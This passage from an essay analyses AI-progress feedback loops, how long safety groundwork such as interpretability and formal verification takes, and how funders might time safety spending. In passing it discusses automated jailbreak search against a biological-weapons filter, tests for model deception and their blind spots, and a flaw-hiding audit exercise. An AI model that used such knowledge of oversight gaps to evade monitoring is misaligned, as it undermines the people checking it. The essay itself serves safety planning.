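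Other published figures lead to very different results. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In one Epoch AI estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when researchers count every stage of training. Putting these figures into the same formula, with research effort still tripling, gives the following strengths.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
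|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

So the loop could already be self-sustaining, or only a seventh as strong as it needs to be. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calculation "very loose". They also wrote that the evidence wasn't overwhelming for any single obstacle and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

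The technology writer Ramez Naam is more confident. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the lowest figure in the table. He links to the same economists' model, so his estimate is not independent support for theirs.

METR's November finding doesn't settle the matter, because a loop can speed up research substantially without sustaining itself. In the economists' model, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the growth of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − s) if people and computers keep increasing at their old rate. A strength of 0.56 gives a multiplier of 2.3. A company whose progress had doubled could therefore still be below the threshold for an explosion, in which case its progress would settle at a faster pace.

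The productivity estimate that Anthropic's staff reported in October, which had doubled in a few months, doesn't put the loop's strength above 1 either. Anthropic's own index has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), so it rose by 7 to 10 points in three or four months. Doubling productivity over that many points gives a strength of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, assuming Anthropic's points are comparable to Epoch's. The true figure would be lower if labour is only part of research effort, and higher if efficiency is growing faster than threefold a year.

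In his reply to METR's report, Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks much of the gain came from catching up with the leading companies. His explanation fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included models from all developers, but fits less well with METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration. In September Naam had argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He can still say so, because a doubling is not runaway acceleration, but the claim is now harder to defend.

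Even a feedback loop stronger than 1 might take a long time to matter. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which feedback only just strong enough for explosive growth may take decades to show up in economic output. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round takes rapidly shrinks towards zero. That is hard to imagine while companies have to train each new model. But superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth, and progress could still be faster than exponential.

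A weak feedback loop is a good argument against an intelligence explosion in 2027, but it is not enough to support a forecast of 2045. Naam expects very rapid progress even without an explosion. Smith, who published Naam's article, thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without one. For superintelligence to take until 2045 or later, the ordinary trend has to slow down as well.

### Experiments, chips, power and money

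The trend could slow because AI runs out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that assigning more agents to a problem produces more and more repetition. Patel disagrees, because he thinks AI research consists largely of work that takes persistence and can be checked, and AI has overtaken people at such work elsewhere. An automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

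Automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Some algorithms also bring large gains only in very large models. If most useful discoveries are like that, automated researchers would soon run out of improvements that work at the model sizes their company can afford. But human researchers may have found mainly such algorithms because they knew bigger computers were coming.

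METR's finding of no major obstacle at Anthropic covers only the next twelve months, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding provides little evidence about the 2030s, when shortages of chips, power and money would matter more.

The economists' figures show how much a shortage would matter. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together they should raise the index by

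6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 17 points a year,

slightly more than the 14 that Epoch measures. Nearly 10 of the 17 come from training compute. If it stopped growing today and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, ten years' worth of progress would take about 24 years. Someone who would otherwise expect superintelligence in 2036 would then expect it in 2050. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though more capable AI might make up for some of the loss.

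Growth can't continue at this rate for decades unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, find that each unit of AI progress already costs more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years, a small sum compared with what AI companies plan to spend. Shortages would delay superintelligence until 2045 only if they became serious before AI was good enough to pay for its own expansion.

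## How long scientific groundwork takes, and whether it can finish

Groundwork helps only if researchers finish enough of it before superintelligence arrives. Comparable work has taken anywhere from eight months to about 45 years to enter use. The range is wide partly because the kinds of research differ, and partly because some counts start from a field's first idea and others from the start of a serious effort. Five to ten years is a fair guess for a well-aimed programme, though optimistic for theory. A programme of that length would probably finish in time if superintelligence has even odds of arriving by 2045, but almost certainly wouldn't if the even-odds date is 2027.

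### Four kinds of groundwork

The theory of learning has at least one clear practical success. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined mathematically what it means for a program to learn a rule from examples. The program must, with high probability, find a rule that is approximately right, using a reasonable amount of data and computation. In 1988 he and Michael Kearns asked whether it was possible to turn a method that barely beats guessing into one that is nearly always right. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it was. Five years later he and Yoav Freund presented a practical version, AdaBoost, which trains a series of weak rules, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to find faces in images fast enough for live video.

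The theory of agents, which studies how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make choices, has had less practical success. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Ten years later, logical induction has had no visible effect on how AI companies train or test models, and the institute has turned mainly to policy. The method is far too slow to run in practice, and nobody has shown that trained networks reason the way it describes.

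Formal verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires. Tony Hoare published a logic for such proofs in 1969. Forty years later, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. In the mid-2010s, Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4 as part of a US military research programme.

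Neural networks are much harder to verify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons of the kind that makes such proofs difficult. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers. Faster methods of proof wouldn't be enough, because researchers also need a precise specification of what to prove. Engineers can specify when a drone must turn, given the distance and speed of another aircraft, but nobody has a comparable specification for "does not deceive its user".

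Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its insides. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the field's early period to 2014 to 2020. Chris Olah and others studied networks that recognise images and found individual neurons that respond to cars or wheels. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers turned to language models and soon got stuck, because most neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts. This mixing lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons.

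They eventually separated much of the jumble with sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, and identified over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. By 2025 they could also follow some chains of concepts. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept of Dallas activates Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. System cards are the reports that AI companies publish with new models.

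Measuring model behaviour can be much quicker. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of automating the search for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The automated method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of people the company pays to find them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives a target date of January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. The company tried the method on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological-weapons filter. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where people had needed weeks or months.

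The human entries gave Anthropic a clear standard to beat. Researchers who want to measure deception have no such standard, which makes it hard to interpret a test that finds no problems. When Anthropic searched a sample of training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow, it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it stopped running the search routinely. That result alone doesn't show whether there were no other conflicts to find or both checks missed the same ones.

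| Kind of groundwork | From the field's first idea to use | From a focused effort to use |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of learning | 1984–2001, 17 years | 1988–2001, 13 years |
| Formal verification | 1969–mid-2010s, about 45 years | Mid-2000s–mid-2010s, about 10 years |
| Interpretability | 2014–2026, 12 years | 2021–2026, 5 years |
| Measurement | – | February–October 2026, 8 months |

The right-hand column is the better guide to current programmes, since most of them build on earlier work. But the table includes only successes. Logical induction would have no end date if it were included, and neither would many forgotten ideas, so typical lead times must be longer than those listed.

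### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a larger sample that includes failures. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes an AI Impacts study of conjectures that its researchers found on Wikipedia in 2014. They recorded when each one was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

Conjectures that are still open can't go into an ordinary average, because nobody knows how long they will take. Leaving them out would make mathematics look much faster than it is. The study used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age, it takes the conjectures that were still open at that age and works out what share of them survived the next period. Multiplying these shares together gives the fraction that remains open after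 t years. The result fits an exponential curve closely:

fraction still open after t years = 2^(−t/117).

The half-life is therefore 117 years, and mathematicians resolve only about 6% of the conjectures in any ten years.

Hisano and Sornette found a faster rate in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), using another Wikipedia list. They dated 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been solved. Their simplest model gives each conjecture a 1% chance of being solved each year, so about 10% would be solved within a decade and half within 69 years. They did not think the data were good enough for a firm conclusion.

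Both lists are distorted in more than one direction. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures triples about every 55 years, roughly in step with the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore recent, and those that already have proofs must have been proved quickly, which makes the waits between conjecture and proof look shorter than they are. Wikipedia's editors are less likely to list a conjecture that was settled within a few years, which makes the waits look longer. Bergal adds that people may remember an old conjecture mostly because somebody solved it, and that especially hard problems may become more famous.

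*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) avoids some of this by making its predictions in advance. It lists 206 open conjectures and applies Laplace's rule, which gives a problem that has been open for n years a 1 in n + 2 chance of being resolved in the next year. Its 90% intervals are 11 to 24 resolutions within five years and 23 to 40 within ten. The ten-year range is 11–19% of the list, two to three times the rate in Bergal's study.

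Sempere's figures may be too high, because Laplace's rule gives a brand-new problem a 50% chance of resolution in its first year. Tom Davidson criticises the rule for this in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), comparing it to predicting that a month-old building will last about another month. But AI may make the figures too low. AI models have solved over half of the research-level problems in the First Proof set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). However, Scientific American reports that most of their help with another collection, the Erdős problems, has been sophisticated literature search.

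Groundwork could take longer than proving a famous conjecture because safety researchers often have to find the right question first, whereas mathematicians already know exactly what a proof has to establish. But it could also go faster, because safety researchers can choose problems that look tractable and can often settle for an approximate answer. They may also work on a problem full time, while a conjecture can go for years with hardly anyone working on it.

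Davidson used AI Impacts' result as one of four guides to when AGI might arrive, but considered it the least informative. He gave more weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For a new goal of this sort, he estimated the chance of success in the first year at between 1 in 300 (conservative) and 1 in 50 (optimistic). In his model, these estimates give a 3% and a 17% chance of success within ten years, respectively.

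By these standards, a ten-year plan to produce a mature science of AI looks unlikely to succeed. But the same method gave AGI only about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, far lower than most forecasters would now estimate. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how AI research was going. A base rate for groundwork could also be too low if a particular field is already doing well, and leaders in interpretability have said this about their field more clearly than leaders in any other.

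### Amodei's deadline for interpretability

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei applied the argument for deciding now to interpretability, the science of how AI systems work internally. He wrote that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such systems work. He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. On these dates, interpretability would probably not be reliable until after such AI exists.

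He therefore wanted to speed up the research and delay the deadline. He asked other companies and academics to assign more people to it, and he argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. Anthropic's own goal, then only about two years away, was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is a lower standard than fully diagnosing very advanced AI.

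Amodei had some evidence that the methods were becoming useful. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But researchers had mapped only a small part of any model. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% at most. An auditor who found no sign of deception among those concepts would still know little about the rest.

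By late 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability regularly, but it had not shown publicly that the methods reliably detect most problems. METR (2026), reviewing a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes interpretability as one of several inputs to Anthropic's alignment assessment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. In February 2026 Anthropic had set a more modest goal for October, that interpretability should add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in meeting this goal, but high confidence in the rest of the assessment. It warned that examining a new model with interpretability might take longer than releasing it.

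On 19 October Anthropic retired the alignment goal that included this target. Its stated reason was that it wanted to think about which goals are most effective, so this isn't an admission that interpretability has failed. Anthropic said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It gave no figure for how many problems its methods find, though a company close to detecting most problems reliably would have had an obvious result to announce.

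If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has about thirteen months left to make the large improvement it would need, and the systems it has to examine are improving too. The company now considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In April, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that keeping risks low would require faster progress on reducing them. So far, progress in interpretability looks closer to the pace of Amodei's bet of five to ten years than to that of the 2027 goal.

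### The completion test

A programme with a lead time of L years helps only if the deadline is more than L years away. Suppose that the deadline has the same chance p of arriving in every year in which it hasn't already arrived. Then the chance that L years pass without it is (1 − p)^L. If the median is m years away, (1 − p)^m is one half, and therefore

P(the programme finishes in time) = 2^(−L/m).

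The table applies this formula to programmes that start at the end of 2026. The three medians roughly match the best-known date, the Metaculus forecast, and the newest forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher. These forecasts are for different events, but the formula works for any event after which the research would be too late.

| Median for the deadline | 5-year programme | 10-year programme |
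|---|---|---|
| 2045 (m = 19) | 83% | 69% |
| 2032 (m = 6) | 56% | 31% |
| 2027 (m = 1) | 3% | 0.1% |
| Equal weight on all three | 48% | 34% |

Shortening a programme from ten years to five helps most with the median forecast of 2032, where it raises the chance of finishing in time by 25 percentage points. With a median of 2045 the gain is 14 points, because the longer programme would probably finish anyway, and with a median of 2027 it is only 3.

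If it is unclear which median is right, averaging the probabilities in each column gives the ten-year programme a 34% chance of finishing in time. Averaging the medians first gives about 8.7 years and a 45% chance, which is too high. If five years pass without the deadline arriving, the median of 2027 was probably wrong, and its weight in the average falls from a third to 2%. A ten-year programme that is halfway through by then has a 71% chance of finishing in time.

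Amodei bet that interpretability would mature in five to ten years, or about three and a half to eight and a half years from now. By the same test, with equal weight on the three medians, interpretability has a 55% chance of being ready in time if it matures at the early end of that range and a 37% chance if it matures at the late end.

These figures treat the lead time as known, which it never is. Suppose instead that the research, like a conjecture, has a constant chance of succeeding each year, with a half-life of h years. The research and the deadline are then in a race, and the chance that the research comes first is its share of their combined yearly rate:

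(1/h) / (1/h + 1/m) = m / (m + h).

If a piece of groundwork is as hard as a famous conjecture, Bergal's half-life of 117 years gives it only a 14% chance of being finished before superintelligence arrives if the median forecast is 2045, Kurzweil's date. The chance falls to 5% for a median of 2032 and under 1% for 2027.

### What the constant yearly chance distorts

If the deadline has a constant chance of arriving each year until it does, the coming year is the most likely one, whatever the median. With a median of 2045, the chance is 17% within five years and 31% within ten. Erdil's forecast for remote work is similar, with a median of about 2045 and a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. But someone who gets 2045 from a steady trend in computing power would put the chance of the deadline arriving in the next few years much lower than 17%. For that person, the table understates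 the chance of finishing a short programme.

The formula does worse with short medians, because it gives late arrival too little probability. Kokotajlo's forecast, with a median of 2030, gave at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, whereas a constant yearly chance with the same median would give only a 10% chance of arrival after about 2039. People who expect AI soon still allow for having misunderstood something basic. In *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the main argument for dates past 2045 is a residual worry about being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

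Davidson's model has a fatter tail. It also assumes a constant yearly chance but treats its value as unknown, so each year without AGI is evidence that the chance is low. In the version he prefers, the probability that L years pass without the event is

m / (m + L).

This gives a ten-year programme a 66% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives if the median forecast is 2045, 38% if it is 2032 and 9% if it is 2027. The first two are close to the earlier results, but the third is about ninety times higher. The table's 0.1% for 2027 is therefore appropriate only for someone who is sure that the yearly chance of superintelligence is one half. For anyone less sure, a 2027 median makes a ten-year programme unlikely to finish first, but the chance is not negligible.

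Trends can also make the chance rise and then fall. If automation of AI research is on course to produce a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, the chance is far higher that year than in 2026. If no such researcher appears, the forecasters have probably missed an obstacle, and the chance for 2029 may be lower. The formulas also assume that the lead time doesn't depend on the deadline, but the AI systems that bring the deadline closer may also speed up the groundwork.

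### Results that are useful before the end

Much scientific groundwork produces useful results before it is finished. Amodei thinks, for example, that every advance in interpretability makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. The completion test counts a programme that finishes even a day late as worthless, which is right for some groundwork but ignores these earlier results.

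Suppose a ten-year programme delivers a tenth of its value at the end of each year. The share it can expect to deliver before the deadline is

(1/10) × [2^(−1/m) + 2^(−2/m) + … + 2^(−10/m)].

This is 82% with a median forecast of 2045, 56% with 2032 and 10% with 2027. Weighting the three equally gives 49%, compared with 34% for a programme that delivers everything at the end. The proportional gain is largest when the deadline is near.

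Few programmes deliver value this evenly. Interpretability comes fairly close, since Anthropic's auditors used its tools while most of a model's concepts were still unmapped. Each new measurement can be useful on its own. A mathematical proof guarantees nothing until it is complete, but researchers can choose a part of a system small enough for them to finish the proof, as Klein's team did with the core of an operating system. Theory probably delivers the least before it is finished, although it can still help people decide what to measure.

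Anthropic had a useful early result from a project to verify that an AI system's outputs come from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that define the model. This would reveal whether an attacker had secretly replaced the model. Work began by April 2026, and the company had a prototype by the end of September. To build it, Anthropic started digitally signing all its internal model traffic, and it has already used the signatures to find one rare, harmless fault. It also changed the project's name from "provable inference" to the broader "inference verification" because it decided it could get the assurance it needs in several ways.

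Partial results can also do harm if people trust them too much. If a deception test catches only half of all deceptive models, a company that takes a pass as proof of honesty might release a model it would otherwise have held back. The test is still valuable to people who know how much it misses. Outside reviewers can catch some of these mistakes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Early results are most useful when researchers also measure how often they are wrong, but researchers racing a deadline will be tempted to skip that step to save time.

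## When to do the work: spreading effort over uncertain dates

The completion test estimates whether a single programme will be ready in time, but funders have to choose among many programmes without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. A year of work can also be worth far more in one decade than in another. In simple models, funders should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, as long as researchers can finish useful work by then.

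### What is worth doing early

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay published by the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord's reason for waiting is that people are nearsighted about time, so someone who waits ten years will know better what to work on. Someone who instead spends that decade making one kind of AI safe may find that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more.

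Other considerations favour an early start. A movement heading the wrong way gains more the sooner it changes course. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early. Early recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement at the start could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research may also need many steps that have to be done in sequence. He was least certain about this last point, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

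He recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction or attracts academics to the subject. A commenter on the essay went further, arguing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it, and that trying things out teaches researchers where to go next. Interpretability research supports the commenter's view, since Anthropic's researchers found out how badly single neurons mix up concepts by studying them and getting stuck.

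Ord's schedule depended on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and leading researchers expected it in 2050. The decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038. By his reasoning, much more of the effort should now go into direct research. In *Broad Timelines* he also says that direct work is probably more neglected today than it will be later, which makes it more valuable today.

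### Work that more people can't speed up

Ord's skyscraper is an example of serial work. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) thinks serial work is the part of alignment most likely to run short of time. In his deliberately simple example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

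If W is the total work in person-years, N the number of researchers and S the longest sequence in years, the job takes at least

max(W/N, S) years.

Some people justify research that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. Soares replies with an example in which alignment work takes 20 researchers 50 years and 40 researchers 25 years. Even 4,000 researchers would need 25 years, because some of the work must be done in sequence. If AGI is 26 years away in this example, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if researchers get all 900 person-years of parallel work done in exchange.

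As a rule of thumb, he treats observing the behaviour of current systems as parallel work, since many people can do it at once. He thinks work that requires the right concepts is more serial. In the worst case, a new generation has to learn a flawed theory before someone young enough to see the problem afresh can replace that theory.

The 25 years are an illustration, and the chance of finishing in time depends heavily on how long the work really takes. By the completion test, a 25-year sequence that starts now has a 40% chance of finishing in time if the median for the deadline is 2045 and a 6% chance if it is 2032. It would probably be late even with 2045, the best-known date, as the median. A five-year sequence would leave much more room.

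Some commenters on Soares's note doubted that the distinction would help anyone choose. One pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve. The same commenter also argued that researchers may need the results of parallel work to find out which serial work matters. This is a serious practical difficulty. For example, logical induction may be the first step in a sequence that alignment needs, or it may lead nowhere, and after ten years researchers still don't know which.

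Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes engineers trying to improve a robot factory. They have to find, build and test a possible improvement, probably several times over, and extra staff can't remove the wait. With an accurate enough simulator, they could test many changes at once. A reliable measure of deception might do the same for alignment by letting many teams test their methods without waiting for one another. That is a reason to work on measurement early, even for someone who cares mostly about theory.

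### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more effort

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models how much effort an early arrival deserves if a late one is more likely, a question that neither Ord's essay nor Soares's note answers. The model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a problem has a threshold D. Researchers solve it completely once their total effort reaches D, and not at all before. Someone with no idea of the scale of D should think it about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units of effort as between 10 and 100. If D lies somewhere between a and b, the chance that a total effort of x is enough is

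P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

A little extra effort raises this chance at the rate

P′(x) = 1 / (x × ln(b/a)).

The value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/x, and the range of possible difficulties affects only the constant of proportionality. For example, suppose the difficulty could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 units. An extra tenth of a unit raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point if everyone else contributes one unit in total, but by only about 0.1 points if they contribute ten.

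Work aimed at a particular arrival date helps only if AI arrives then, so its value also depends on the probability p of that date. Cotton-Barratt adds a factor n for how relevant today's work will be, and writes r for the total effort that the problem will receive before the deadline. The weight of an extra unit of work is then

p × n / r.

Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2045. Researchers will have put in 1 unit of effort by 2028 and 10 by 2045.

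| | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total effort by then | 1 | 10 |
| Weight of an extra unit | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Weight if early-arrival work is 30% as tractable | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Weight if success grows with the square root of effort | 0.20 | 0.25 |

An extra unit of work aimed at 2028 is worth two and a half times as much as one aimed at 2045, although 2028 is only a quarter as likely. The ranking reverses if work for 2028 is less than 40% as tractable as work for 2045. Groundwork for 2028 may well fall below that threshold, because there is no time for long sequences of steps. But researchers preparing for 2028 can study systems very similar to the ones they are worried about, so nearsightedness does less harm to their work than to work for 2045.

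One reader of Ord's essay objected that early workers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for others, so their extra contribution cancels out. This is right if AI arrives in 2045, because a unit of work then adds the same amount to the total whether somebody does it in 2026 or in 2040. But if AI arrives in 2028, hardly anyone has time to do the work later, so much less of the early workers' extra contribution cancels out.

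Work that helps on either date is even more valuable. Its weight is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 if someone does it now, but only 0.08 if they wait until 2029. This supports starting early, even without assuming that superintelligence will arrive early.

The advantage of preparing for 2028 also shrinks as more people do it. Once work for 2028 reaches 2.5 units, its weight falls to 0.20/2.5, or 0.08, the same as for 2045, and effort is split 20 to 80, like the probabilities. Any further work for 2028 is worth less than extra work for 2045. With the lower tractability, the weights are equal at 0.75 units, so the single unit in the example is already too much.

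Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates comparing AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on later arrival. But he had only five to eight estimates of each quantity, and they varied widely. Combining the extremes gives ratios from 0.12 to about 150.

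His other model gives the opposite ranking. It assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total work done on a problem is still a 1% increase decades later. With logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The value of working on each date then depends on the probability of that date divided by the work already done on it. His colleagues' median estimate was that the early problem had received a third as much work as the later one, so work on early arrival is worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on late arrival. This makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. He thinks the correct answer is somewhere between the two models, and that work aimed at late arrival should mainly try to attract more people, which is close to Ord's advice from 2014.

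The logarithm is also open to doubt, and Cotton-Barratt warns that his results depend on it. His separate article on the "law of logarithmic returns" gives some evidence for it across whole fields. For example, the running total of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would imply. But he also cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones, and much of alignment research is new. With a square root, extra work loses value more slowly as the total grows, and 2045 comes out slightly ahead, as the last row of the table shows. The case for favouring early arrival is therefore real, but a different assumption about returns can overturn it.

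### How fast to spend the money

Money is easier to save for later than researchers' time, and it earns interest. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated how much funders should spend each year. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI development, and saves the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, trained people and safe models. Influence ranges from personal contacts to legislation.

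Together, research and influence determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) × s(t) × d(t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, s(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d(t) allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer's best guess was that savings would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% within ten years, and that the discount for other disasters was 2% a year.

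The table gives the best average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. It shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different passages.

| Median arrival of AGI | Easy problem | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule makes success 39% more likely if the median is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty. The improvement is less than 2% if the median is 2050 and the problem is hard, so the schedule matters most when time is short.

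If the problem is hard, the funder should spend faster when AGI is near and slower when it is far away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. With little time, she has to spend quickly to reach the steep part at all, but with more time she can let her savings grow first. The curve also weakens Cotton-Barratt's conclusion. If preparedness is still far below the steep part, an extra unit of work achieves very little, even if hardly anyone else is contributing. Cook and Corlouer found some cases in which the funder should save for a late arrival even though the median arrival date is 2030. These cases are rare, because the steep part has to be reachable within a few decades, other disasters have to be unlikely, and influence has to remain affordable or unimportant.

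A higher discount for other disasters moves the modelled spending earlier, and slower growth in savings reduces it each year, though it stays above what funders were spending in 2022. The modelled chance of success is about 32% with the full $4 billion, 9% with a tenth of that, and 67% with ten times as much.

A warning just before AGI arrives also helps. Success becomes 36% more likely than with no warning if funders can spend a tenth of their money in the last six months, and 56% more likely if they can spend a fifth over the last year. If Lifland's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher is right, METR's November assessment of Anthropic was a warning of about this length. Somewhat surprisingly, Cook and Corlouer found that expecting a warning is also a reason to spend more beforehand.

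They also found that funders should spend faster if research is highly serial. This result surprised them, and they left it for later work. Unlike Soares, they use "serial" to mean that research gets more expensive as it accumulates, because only a few people can solve the problems that remain. No research in their model has to take 25 years regardless of funding, so the model is little help in deciding whether to start a long theoretical programme now.

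A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% annual chance of a disaster unrelated to AI was far too high, and suspected that something was wrong with the model because spending peaks after the most likely year for AGI. The late peak is less strange than it looks, because most of the probability in a typical AI forecast falls after its most likely year, and the savings keep growing in the meantime.

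The assumption that savings would grow has held up worst. Cook and Corlouer named the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as one of the crucial funders, and FTX went bankrupt the next month. They also admit that their model does not account well for research the funder doesn't control, which now includes a great deal of safety work at AI companies. The exact percentages are therefore of little use today. The broader finding, that funders who expect AGI soon should spend much faster than they earn interest, is easier to believe because it held under most of the assumptions they tried.

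### Planning for more than one date

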